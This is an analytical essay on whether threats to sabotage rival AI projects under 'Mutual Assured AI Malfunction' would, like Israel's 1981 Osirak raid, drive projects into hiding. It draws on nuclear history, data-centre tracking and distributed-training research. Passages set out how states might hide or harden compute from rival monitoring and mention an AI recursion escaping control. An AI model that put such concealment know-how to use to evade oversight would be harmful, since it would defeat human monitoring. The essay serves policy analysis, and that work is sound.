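# The Osirak precedent as an objection to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

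## The sabotage threat in MAIM and the argument from Osirak

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between states competing to build very powerful artificial intelligence. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, introduced the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Under MAIM, if a state seeks sole control of the most powerful AI, its rivals sabotage the effort or threaten to. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that states expecting this response will not try. One objection, based on a comparison with Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor, is that threats of sabotage would drive AI projects into hiding and perhaps speed them up.

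### Why a state would sabotage a rival

In the MAIM proposal, "superintelligence" means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, argues that a state with sole access to superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might find a way around its rivals' nuclear arsenals. Promises of good behaviour would not help much. In the paper's example, Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that superintelligence would be used only for peaceful ends.

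They worry most that a state could reach such a monopoly through an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors with very little human supervision. Research in which AI merely assists people does not count. A recursion could turn a short lead in time into a long lead in capability. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the prospect of doing a decade's worth of research in a year. At that rate, a six-month head start would equal five years of ordinary research. A recursion might also escape the control of the state that began it, which would give even that state's allies a reason to want it stopped. It is therefore MAIM's main example of a red line, an act that a state says or implies it will answer with force or sabotage.

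Hendrycks and Khoja think that states have the capability for sabotage as well as the motive, at least for now. The most advanced AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so big and so hot that a state could not easily put them underground. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centre facilities in the Middle East on March 1, 2026, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. Iranian state media said the Bahrain site was hit because it supported American military and intelligence work. The attack is therefore evidence that data centres are vulnerable, but it is little evidence of whether a state would attack one to stop an AI from being built.

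A worried rival's possible responses form an escalation ladder, from mild to catastrophic. The lowest rung is spying on the project. Above it come covert interference, open cyberattacks, and then physical strikes on data centres and their power supply, with the threat of a wider war at the top. In MAIM, a maiming attack is any attack on a rival's AI project, from covert interference upwards. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), extends the ladder as far as nuclear weapons, though he thinks each step up is much less likely than the one below. A state that has not said exactly where its red line lies can also use a small act of sabotage to show a rival that it has come too close.

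### A prediction and a recommendation

People use the name MAIM for two claims. The descriptive claim is that states will behave this way. The normative claim is that they should make sure each can still see and disable the other's AI projects. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complained that the original paper left it unclear which claim it was making. A defender of the proposal, commenting under their article, agreed that the paper could have been clearer and said that AI projects are currently easy for states to watch and cripple, and that states should work to keep them that way as the technology changes. In practice that could mean keeping computing power in a few large sites, being open about where it is and what it is doing, and refraining from hardening, which means making a facility more difficult to damage or penetrate.

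Delaney estimates the probability of the descriptive claim, taking the United States as the leader and China as the rival. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if America alone gets superintelligence. If it does, he sees a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage delays American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States backs down. Multiplying these gives about 25%. The estimates are one analyst's guesses, and he treats the three steps as largely independent, but they suggest how someone can take MAIM seriously and still think the claim is probably false.

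The prediction has some basis, however. According to the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), the American think tank CNAS published a report in September 2026 suggesting military strikes on Chinese data centres to keep China from being first to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks. The report shows that the idea has reached people who write for governments, though a think tank's suggestion is far from a government's plan.

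The Osirak objection applies to both MAIM's prediction and its recommendation. If states respond to the danger of sabotage by hiding their projects, the prediction that sabotage will hold them back looks weaker. And if the threats themselves cause the hiding, a government that follows the recommendation helps destroy the visibility it wants to preserve.

### Disabling a project beforehand

The name MAIM echoes nuclear mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither of two states strikes first because the other could still destroy it in return. MAD allows states to possess weapons and deters their use through the threat of retaliation. Under MAIM, a rival disables an AI project before it yields anything, even if no one has attacked first. Hendrycks and Khoja liken this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

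Hendrycks and Khoja use the difference to set aside several criticisms. Wildeford and Delaney listed seven conditions that make MAD work, including that the victim of an attack knows who launched it and keeps enough weapons to hit back. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither, because the risk of losing its project may deter a state even if it would not learn who sabotaged it.

That reply seems right, but visibility, another item on the same list, is harder to set aside. Retaliation requires a state to notice missiles coming towards it, whereas sabotage requires it to notice research inside another country's buildings and judge how far along that research is. Secrecy also has opposite effects in the two systems. Submarines that nobody can find make MAD more stable because they guarantee that some weapons will survive to retaliate, but a hidden AI project makes MAIM less stable because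 rivals can't sabotage a project they can't find.

The penalties also differ. A state that defies a nuclear threat may lose its cities. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND argue that giving up an AI project leaves a state about as badly off as having it sabotaged, since it loses the project either way. If they are right, and if the sabotage stays limited, a state that secretly pursues such a project and gets caught ends up not much worse off than one that never tried. The nuclear comparison supports MAIM least on this point, and the history of attacks on nuclear programmes begins to look relevant.

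### The objection in four premises

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Israel's government feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons. Iraq then built a larger, secret weapons programme based on enriching uranium, and inspectors learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War.

Supporters of preventive strikes, meaning attacks to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have, have long had a use for this story. The foreword to a study of the raid by Peter Ford, which a US Air Force institute published, notes that people often raise it as a possible model. The objection to MAIM draws the opposite lesson from the same case. No critic of MAIM appears to have published the argument with Osirak in it by name. It joins a finding of historians, about what Iraq did after the raid, to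 points that critics of MAIM have made about hidden AI projects. The following steps are a reconstruction:

1. Israel's strike led Iraq to hide its nuclear weapons programme and to enlarge it.
2. Iraq's response reflects how states generally respond to such attacks.
3. A state with an AI project can respond in the same way.
4. A threat of sabotage has the same effect as an attack.

Therefore MAIM may hide, and hasten, the very projects that its authors want to prevent.

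Premise 1 is that the 1981 strike caused Iraq's programme to grow. Everyone can agree that the programme grew after the strike, but historical evidence has to establish how much of that growth the strike caused. The argument also needs Premise 2 because one case proves little, and Iraq under Saddam Hussein may have been unusual.

Several writers on AI offer support for premise 3. Wildeford and Delaney point out that states might develop powerful AI in relative secrecy by concealing data centres, for instance underground, or by spreading the computing over many places. RAND researchers quoted in Jack Clark's *Import AI 430* (2025) recommend "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers" to a state that wants its AI programme to survive an attack. Their advice is conditional on the path to advanced AI requiring enormous amounts of computing power. These writers show that such measures are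 an obvious thing to try, but none of them shows that a state could carry them all out cheaply or in time.

Premise 4 is the one that the Iraqi case cannot support by itself, because Israel attacked Osirak and did not merely threaten it. The closest thing to an argument for the premise is in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold. He expects states to turn to extreme secrecy and counter-espionage where falling behind could mean subordination to a rival. They might also spread false information to make their AI look less advanced than it is. He writes that this would be rational for China, because it would want to do everything it could to prevent sabotage. In this scenario, the prospect of an attack is enough to make states conceal their progress. Karl Mueller makes a similar point from the defender's side in *The Artificial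 General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He lists concealment and deception among the ways to discourage a preventive attack, and stresses that a state takes such measures in advance.

The objection also has some force without premise 4. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to go beyond threats and apply escalating interventions when a rival presses on, and they treat early acts of sabotage as messages. So if MAIM works as they describe, some projects will be attacked. For those projects, the first three premises would be enough, provided that a state reacts to a minor act of sabotage as it would to an air raid. That is a big assumption, because a government that loses a few weeks of work may simply fix the damage.

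### Concealment, resolve and acceleration

The conclusion conflates three effects that a threat might have on its target. The concealment claim is that the target hides its project, the resolve claim is that it wants the project more than before, and the acceleration claim is that it finishes the project sooner.

Any one of these can be true while the other two are false. If a rival threatens to sabotage an AI project that would otherwise take five years, the government running it might move the work to a secret underground site on the same budget and lose two years to the digging. The project would then be hidden, but the government would be no more determined and would finish later. Or the government might become more determined and double the budget, but spend all the extra money on air defences and spare equipment around its existing data centre, in plain view, leaving the finishing date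 unchanged. Or it might merge three laboratories into one because a single site is cheaper to guard, and find that the merged laboratory needs only four years. The project would then finish sooner without any increase in determination or secrecy.

Whether Iraq hid its nuclear programme after 1981 is also a separate question from whether it got closer to a bomb than it would have with Osirak intact.

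MAIM's critics do not support the three claims equally. Arnold's argument is about concealment. Mueller comes close to the resolve claim when he warns, in Kreps and colleagues, that openly attacking a rival's military capabilities, including its military AI, may convince the rival that the attacker is a threat it needs to reduce. The acceleration claim has the least support, and some of what Mueller says counts against it. He expects protective measures to cost money, reduce efficiency, and possibly slow a state's own AI work.

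Yet concealment could damage MAIM even if the other two claims proved false. Hendrycks and Khoja say that their framework keeps rival projects "visible and vulnerable", and sabotage requires both. Greater resolve would be unwelcome, but a rival could still disrupt a determined project it can see. Hendrycks and Khoja even find some use in open defiance, since a state that hardens its project and refuses to negotiate has shown its rivals what it intends. Acceleration would leave rivals less time to act, depending partly on the speed of a recursion, which Hendrycks and Khoja put at months to years and David Abecassis, one of their critics, puts at possibly days to weeks. If a project is hidden, rivals may have no warning at all, even if it moves slowly.

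The hiding does not have to be complete, either. Arnold describes two errors a state may make when it observes a rival poorly. It may miss a real advance, leaving the rival to reach superintelligence undisturbed, or it may see a danger that does not exist. In his example of the second error, American officials notice China stockpiling advanced chips and prepare to sabotage a superintelligence project, when China only meant to set up a national cloud computing service. Secrecy makes both errors more likely, so it can protect dangerous projects and bring on attacks against harmless ones. It also undermines the agreements that deterrence under MAIM is meant to lead to. Delaney argues that without confidence in the other side's compliance, each state feels pressure to break out first, and he names a secret dash for superintelligence as one way the arrangement could end.

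The defender who commented under Wildeford and Delaney's article accepts much of this. The commenter writes that a state could subvert MAIM by hiding its progress and by dispersing and hardening its computers, which would make its rivals less confident that an attack would work. The commenter proposes drawing the red line earlier, so that a state could threaten to maim any large underground data centre while its rival was still building it. That would extend the threat from the AI project to the attempt to protect it, and it would work only against construction that the threatening state's spies and satellites could find.

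## The 1981 strike on Iraq's reactor and the record of similar attacks

Whether Israel's raid on Osirak enlarged Iraq's weapons programme depends partly on how much the reactor could have contributed to it. A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and a country's choice between them affects how easily outsiders can see what it is doing.

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, to about 90% for a weapon, by separating atoms that differ slightly in weight. Gas centrifuges do this by spinning uranium gas very fast, and electromagnetic separators by bending beams of uranium ions with magnets. Either kind of plant can fit inside an ordinary-looking factory. Plutonium forms in a reactor when the more common isotope, uranium-238, absorbs neutrons, and chemists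 then have to separate the plutonium from the highly radioactive fuel. A reactor is large and recognisable, and Iraq depended on foreigners to build and fuel one.

### From the French deal to the raid

Iraq first asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, according to the political scientist Dan Reiter in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005). France refused, but in 1975 it agreed to sell Iraq two other reactors instead. The larger was a 70-megawatt research reactor, cooled by a pool of ordinary water and much worse at making plutonium. That September Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon".

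Israel spent years trying to stop the project before bombing the reactor. Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, describes the campaign in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. Israel lobbied France, then leaked stories to the press, then turned to violence. In April 1979, explosions hit a warehouse on the French coast where the reactor core was awaiting shipment. Bombs went off at the offices of French and Italian suppliers, and assassins killed three scientists working on the project. Ramberg attributes all this to Israel, while Reiter writes only that Israeli agents may have been responsible for the killings. In September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran, Iranian jets also bombed the reactor but did only minor damage.

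These episodes are the part of the Iraqi case most like the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder, and they provoked little of the reaction the Osirak objection predicts. Iraq kept inspectors out for a few months after the Iranian raid, saying the site was unsafe. Otherwise it kept building the same reactor in the same place, with French engineers on site.

Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, proposed an air strike to his security cabinet in October 1980. His deputy and the head of military intelligence were among those who questioned whether Iraq could build a bomb, but Begin prevailed. On 7 June 1981, eight F-16s destroyed the larger reactor in under two minutes. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* puts the death toll at ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian.

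### What Osirak could have produced

Reiter collected estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made in a year: about 1 kg according to the CIA, 2 kg according to the Iraqis, 4 kg according to the French and 8 kg according to the Israelis. The most sophisticated bomb designs need around 5 kg, so Iraq would have needed five years to make enough for one bomb by the CIA's estimate, and seven or eight months by Israel's. The US Congressional Research Service thought it would likely have taken ten to thirty years.

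These figures don't account for efforts to stop Iraq. Osirak was under safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to detect military use of civilian nuclear material. IAEA inspectors would have visited every two to four weeks. French technicians were always on site and filed daily reports, and the contract let them stay until 1989. Reiter writes that diverting enough plutonium for one weapon would have taken some 1,200 movements of radioactive uranium rods, weighing up to 20 kg each, in and out of the pool. Iraq would also have had to falsify the operating records and explain to France, its only supplier, why it was using so much fuel. If France had become suspicious, it could have ended the effort by stopping fuel shipments.

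Nobody tested these arrangements, because the reactor never ran. The IAEA and Iraq had not yet settled the detailed inspection rules, and Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, told Congress that there was no provision for cameras. Iraq had also shut inspectors out in 1980. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed on during that episode and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. His argument seems stronger than Richter's, since Iraq would have had to fool the technicians for at least several months. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) reports that American documents released four decades after the raid suggest the Europeans building the reactor had secretly contained Iraq's ambitions.

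The reactor's fuel may have been a more direct danger than the plutonium. In 1980 France delivered about 12 kg of weapons-grade uranium, enriched to 93%. The raid did not remove the uranium, and after invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to turn it into a bomb but ran out of time.

### The secret programme

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) is a history of the Iraqi programme based on sources that became available after the American invasion of 2003. She interviewed several of the programme's scientists, including Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist who came to run it. Ramberg quotes her describing a programme in "drift" on the eve of the strike and a "directionless and disorganized" effort to get a bomb. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, she argues that Iraq wanted know-how from Osirak in case it later obtained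 a better reactor that no one inspected, and did not expect Osirak itself to supply the plutonium.

Jafar was in custody when Israel bombed the reactor. Saddam brought him back to the programme in September 1981 and told him that Iraq needed a deterrent against Israel and that the goal was now to build a weapon in secret. Braut-Hegghammer also dates the new programme to that month. In a 2010 article quoted in Media Matters' *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome To Justify Pre-Emptive Strike* (2011), she writes that it had its own organisation and staff, ample money and a clear mandate from Saddam.

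Iraq then tried to hide its weapons programme. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons, because leaving would reveal the programme. IAEA inspectors could keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins while the weapons work continued elsewhere. Reiter reports that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis to scatter and disguise their plants and to mask the heat they gave off. The concealment worked well enough that in 1991 the Americans did not know where significant parts of the programme were, and their bombers missed them.

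Accounts differ somewhat on how directly the raid caused this. The Duelfer Report, the CIA's 2004 account of Iraq's weapons programmes, describes a slower shift. In a passage quoted in Jeffrey Lewis's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), it dates the turn to clandestine enrichment to "the mid-1980s" and attributes it to both the raid and Iraq's failure to replace the reactor. If that failure mattered a lot, the outcome depended on France as well as Israel, because a rebuilt reactor might have kept more of Iraq's nuclear work in the open.

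The Iraqi testimony also calls for some caution. Lewis writes that the scientists unanimously denied that Osirak was part of a secret weapons effort, but Khidhir Hamza, one of the best known of them, said publicly that he went to France to buy the reactor as a step towards a bomb. Men who had worked on Saddam's weapons had an obvious reason to describe them as a response to Israeli aggression. Their account of motives is therefore weaker evidence than events such as Jafar's return and the creation of a separate organisation.

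Braut-Hegghammer concludes that the strike set off a secret weapons programme where Iraq had none before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. In a line that Carpenter and Grufman quote, she judges that the most important consequence was the "transformation and intensification" of Iraq's efforts.

### Where the staff and budget figures come from

Many accounts of Osirak quantify that intensification, saying that Iraq's programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion afterwards. Reiter gives these figures in his article, and later writers relied on him for the programme's growth. RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012) quotes one of them, the political scientist Colin Kahl.

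Reiter cites a memoir by Jafar and a television interview with Hamza. All four numbers are in the transcript of the interview, CNN's *National Terrorism Alert Goes Up; Interview With Saddam's Bomb Maker* (2003). Hamza described the $400 million as money Iraq had already invested in the French reactor and its associated Italian plants, not as a budget. He gave $10 billion as the investment in the secret enrichment programme, without saying over what period. The comparison is therefore between the cost of some imported equipment and that of an entire clandestine industry, and dividing one by the other does not show how much faster Iraq was spending.

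Hamza is also a poor witness. Hussein Kamal, Saddam's son-in-law, who defected in 1995, called him a "professional liar". Another Iraqi physicist, Imad Khadduri, said Hamza had done little weapons work, and David Albright, a former inspector who had once written an article with Hamza, concluded that he had begun to exaggerate. Two former senior American officials, Richard Perle and James Woolsey, defended him. The interview took place six weeks before the United States invaded Iraq, and Hamza told his hosts that he supported a war to remove Saddam, which gave him a reason to make the programme sound enormous. He was also not entirely consistent, saying that Iraq was going to have a bomb by 1990 "anyway" and, moments later, that cheating with Osirak would have been difficult and slow.

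Other evidence supports a large expansion. Khadduri, who was dismissive of Hamza, recalled "unlimited resources" after the attack. In a passage quoted in +972 Magazine's *Don't believe Bibi*, the journalist Bob Woodward wrote that the secret programme had 5,000 people. The staff probably grew from hundreds to thousands, but the exact multiples that people quote are very unreliable.

### The case that the strike worked

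Considerable evidence supports the strike's defenders. Saddam wanted a bomb before 1981. Besides his public remark of 1975, he repeatedly told aides privately between 1978 and 1981 that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel. The strike also closed Iraq's plutonium route to a bomb. France would not rebuild Osirak, and a secret Iraqi reactor project begun in 1985 never got beyond theoretical studies. When war came in 1991, Iraq had no nuclear weapon.

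Jeremy Tamsett made this case most fully in 2004, arguing that the raid pushed Iraq into uranium enrichment, which proved too hard for it. Reiter objects that Tamsett assumed the reactor could make 25 kg of plutonium a year, three times even the Israeli estimate. Reiter also argues that Iraq would have had no bomb by 1991 with or without the raid, because its scientists had not yet solved several problems common to any design, such as how to shape the explosives that compress the core.

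Iraq had one working centrifuge by August 1990 and plans for a thousand. Jafar expected enough uranium for a first bomb by 1993 or 1994, and Albright estimated enough for two by 1995. Saddam's invasion of Kuwait led to the war that ended the program. The fact that Iraq had no bomb in 1991 is weak evidence that the raid worked, because it owes so much to a blunder Saddam made nine years after the raid for unrelated reasons.

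The disagreement is about what Saddam would have done without the raid once he found out that Osirak could not give him a bomb. If he would have accepted inspections and made little progress for another decade, the raid brought Iraq closer to a weapon. If he would have started a secret enrichment programme by 1983 anyway, the raid changed much less. It may even have slowed Iraq down by denying it the experience of running Osirak. Reiter accepts that frustration might eventually have driven Iraq to work in secret, but thinks the raid made this happen sooner.

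The evidence on whether Saddam had ordered a weapon before the strike is thin. Reiter, relying on Hamza's memoir, reports that in December 1979 Saddam directly ordered his scientists to build one in breach of the treaty, which would suggest that a secret programme was coming sooner or later. But Marion Messmer, in *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran's nuclear programme* (2024), writes that before the attack there was no clear instruction to develop a weapon.

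Premise 1 is fairly well supported on secrecy and size. Soon after the raid, Iraq moved its weapons work out of the inspectors' sight and put far more people on it. The acceleration claim, that Iraq got closer to a bomb than it otherwise would have, may be true, but it depends on a guess about what Saddam would have done without the raid.

### Attacks on other nuclear programmes

Premise 2 is that Iraq's reaction was typical, but there are few cases to test it on. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) summarise their research on every known attack on a nuclear facility since 1941. Most took place during wars. They counted only two in peacetime, both by Israel, against Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Some attacks delayed the target's progress. The two peacetime strikes were easier because each country had put its most important facilities in one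 place. Attacks also sometimes scared off foreign suppliers, as happened with France, which had supplied Iraq.

Syria's case fits the objection poorly. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft bombed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help at al-Kibar. Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep the IAEA from learning more about the site, but it showed no visible increase in resolve, and no one has shown that it then built a larger programme. Ramberg attributes this to Syria's lack of the scientific capacity to rebuild. That is plausible, although the civil war that broke out in 2011 would have made a second attempt difficult for any government. The strike also did not drive the project into secrecy, because Syria had been hiding the reactor from the start.

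In her policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer suggests a pattern that would fit both countries. A state with hardly any nuclear industry may decide after an attack that starting again isn't worth the effort. A state with a partly developed industry may give up or press on, since the attack makes a bomb harder to build but also more desirable. A state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly, has scientists and officials with a stake in doing so, and may speed up its program. She offers this as a hypothesis, and there are too few cases to treat it as much more than that. If it is right, premise 2 is too general, because the reaction depends on how much skill and industry survive the attack.

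Fuhrmann finds that attackers tend to choose authoritarian countries with which they have a history of violent conflict, so the attacked states are not a random sample. Such countries may have been more likely to keep pursuing a bomb whether or not anyone attacked them, which makes their persistence afterwards weaker evidence of the strike's effect. Attackers also tend to avoid targets that can hurt them badly. The United States seriously considered striking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it, partly because of the expected military consequences, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The record therefore contains almost no evidence of how a great power reacts when a rival destroys its most important project in peacetime.

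Countries can also learn from strikes on others. Reiter writes that the attack on Osirak led Iran and North Korea, as well as Iraq, to disperse and hide their facilities. Fuhrmann and Kreps likewise thought that Iran had probably learned from the Israeli raids. In 2009 Iran revealed a secret enrichment plant near Qom.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran is the most advanced country to have had its nuclear programme attacked in this way, and defenders of MAIM cite American action against it as a model. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites during a twelve-day war. An article in Lawfare credited the American strikes with setting the programme back and apparently stabilising the conflict, and suggested that they might deter other states. But another war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further attacks on nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear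 watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

The physical damage from the June 2025 strikes on Iran is fairly clear. Francois Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that they destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that outsiders knew to be operating. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. The IAEA's last figure for Iran's uranium enriched close to weapons grade is 440.9 kg, as of 13 June 2025. The agency cannot establish the stock's current size, form or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

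Diplomacy has not restored inspectors' access. In June 2026 the warring sides signed a memorandum on ending the war, and Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, expected inspections to go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). By September he was complaining that inspectors had had almost no access to any Iranian facility for six months. In November Murphy reported that the only inspections of the previous quarter had been at Bushehr, an undamaged power station. Iran's stated reasons for restricting access were security concerns and an American offer of rewards for nuclear information (EconoTimes, *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access*, 2026).

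This is good evidence for the concealment claim. Inspectors could measure Iran's most dangerous material before the strikes, and they have been unable to in the year and a half since. A change in Iran's intentions is much harder to establish. Iranian leaders had long declared that they opposed nuclear weapons. Messmer wrote in December 2024 that American intelligence did not think they had decided to build any, though Israeli strikes that October had intensified a domestic debate about whether Iran needed them. Iran may be keeping inspectors away from its uranium because it is racing for a bomb, because it fears their findings would help future attackers choose targets, or because it wants to trade access for something in negotiations.

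There is also no good evidence that Iran is moving faster toward a bomb. It has lost its known enrichment plants, which should slow it down unless it has others or can build a bomb with what it already has. In 2011 Braut-Hegghammer named Iran as the kind of state in which an attack could hasten a bomb. Nobody outside Iran can yet tell whether she was right, partly because the attacks led to the IAEA losing the access it would need to find out.

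## Whether an AI project could be hidden or speeded up

Premise 3 of the Osirak objection is that a state with an AI project can respond to an attack as Iraq did, by hiding the work and putting more effort into it. Iraq's enrichment plants could pass for ordinary factories, and Saddam could greatly expand a small weapons program. A leading AI project in 2026 is much more conspicuous and already has enormous resources.

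### Hiding the computers

Developers build the most advanced AI models with very large numbers of specialised chips, which they prefer to keep together so that the chips can exchange data quickly. Nearly all the electricity the chips use turns into heat, which the site has to remove. As of November 2026, the computers at the largest site, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, could draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

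Epoch finds these sites without spies, by reading company announcements and building permits and studying satellite images. It sometimes infers a site's power from the cooling equipment visible outside. It reckons that about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. A government with its own satellites and agents should do better. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's point about the size and heat of the leading sites.

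It is a fairly easy test, though, because most of the sites on Epoch's list are in the United States, where companies like to announce them. A secret project in China would be harder to find. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) does include an estimate for Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, putting its computing capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's giant site in Tennessee.

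Epoch concedes that data centres drawing less than 100 megawatts are harder to find, and that together they can use a lot of power. In September 2026 its tracking covered 86 sites, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. The rest is not necessarily secret, since Epoch leaves out many older and smaller facilities. So there is good evidence that a state can't hide a giant data centre, but much weaker evidence that it can't hide a large amount of computing power spread across small sites.

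### Spreading the work out

The dispersed training that Wildeford and Delaney have in mind is difficult because in ordinary training the chips must constantly exchange updates. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for a while and combine their results less often, so the connections between groups can be much slower. Google is among the companies developing these methods. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) presents a version that works across distant data centres and copes better with hardware failures.

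Dispersing a project would not necessarily hide it. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites, connected by 4,800 km of optical fibre, and concludes that it is technically feasible. But each site would draw more than 400 megawatts on average, about half as much as San Diego, and a rival could find sites of that size. The state would gain resilience, because losing one site need not end the run.

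Many small sites connected over the ordinary internet would be harder to spot, but so far they have been far too weak to compete. The largest models trained this way used about a thousandth of the computation of leading models such as Grok 4, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that states cannot hide data centres as large as the leading ones, but that developers could disperse the training of models on the scale of older ones, although efficiency falls steeply as size increases. Rahman recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing to detect such training.

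How much this lag matters depends on how fast competitors can train their models. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that by December 2025 a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 training runs a month the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. If a hidden network took five months over one such run, the Atlanta site could do more than a hundred in the same time, so in a race the hidden project would fall further and further behind.

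A pause in the AI race can help a hidden project catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in which the United States and China freeze their most advanced AI while inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the less time a secret project needs to reach the frozen frontier. A follower six months behind catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it has as much computing power as the leader, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This is awkward for MAIM, which aims at something like a standstill. The longer its threats held the frontier still, the easier it would become for a hidden project to reach it.

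Better algorithms could also reduce the need for giant sites. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that some advances in AI do not depend on big clusters in specific places, and questions how MAIM would stop them. Wildeford and Delaney likewise note that work on algorithms needs no fixed location. Bombing cannot destroy ideas, but researchers usually need a lot of computing power to find out which ones work, so most of this research still depends on data centres.

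### Hiding what the computers do

A state may be able to hide an AI project inside a data centre that every rival already knows about. Epoch notes that one data centre can do many jobs at once and that its owners can divide it among several users. An intelligence recursion could therefore begin there as a change of software, which satellite images might not show.

Here MAIM's defenders depend on espionage. Hendrycks and Khoja write that security at most AI laboratories is so lax that a well-resourced state can get at their information. That is probably true today, but it seems the part of their case least likely to last. A government that expected sabotage could vet staff, restrict access and disconnect its most sensitive systems from the internet at a small fraction of the cost of burying a data centre. These measures would slow its researchers down, as Hendrycks and Khoja say, and might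 not keep every spy out. If they worked, rivals would know where the computers were but not what they were being used for, so they could still attack but would have to guess when.

### The cost of hardening

Building a data centre underground does more to protect it from bombs than to hide it, since it still needs a huge power supply and somewhere to send the heat. MAIM's proponents estimate that an underground site would take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars. The cost is less of a deterrent than it was. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon alone has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, most of it for new infrastructure.

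The extra construction time is a bigger problem, because a state that put its main project underground in the middle of a race would probably lose. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A data centre that takes two years to build above ground would take at least six below it. If the record kept doubling at that rate for the four extra years, it would rise about a hundredfold. Growth will probably slow well before then, and the builders could install the newest chips at the last moment, but the chips would have to fit the space, power and cooling planned years earlier.

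Governments have cheaper options, and the United Arab Emirates is considering several. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Iran's strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres in March 2026 led Emirati officials to reconsider a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. They will now probably build a network of data centres around the country instead of one 26-square-kilometre campus. They may put some underground and those with the most sensitive data inside mountains, and they plan to add air defences. The first phase, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt site, is going ahead with some extra protection. G42, the Emirati company in charge, says work is progressing as planned.

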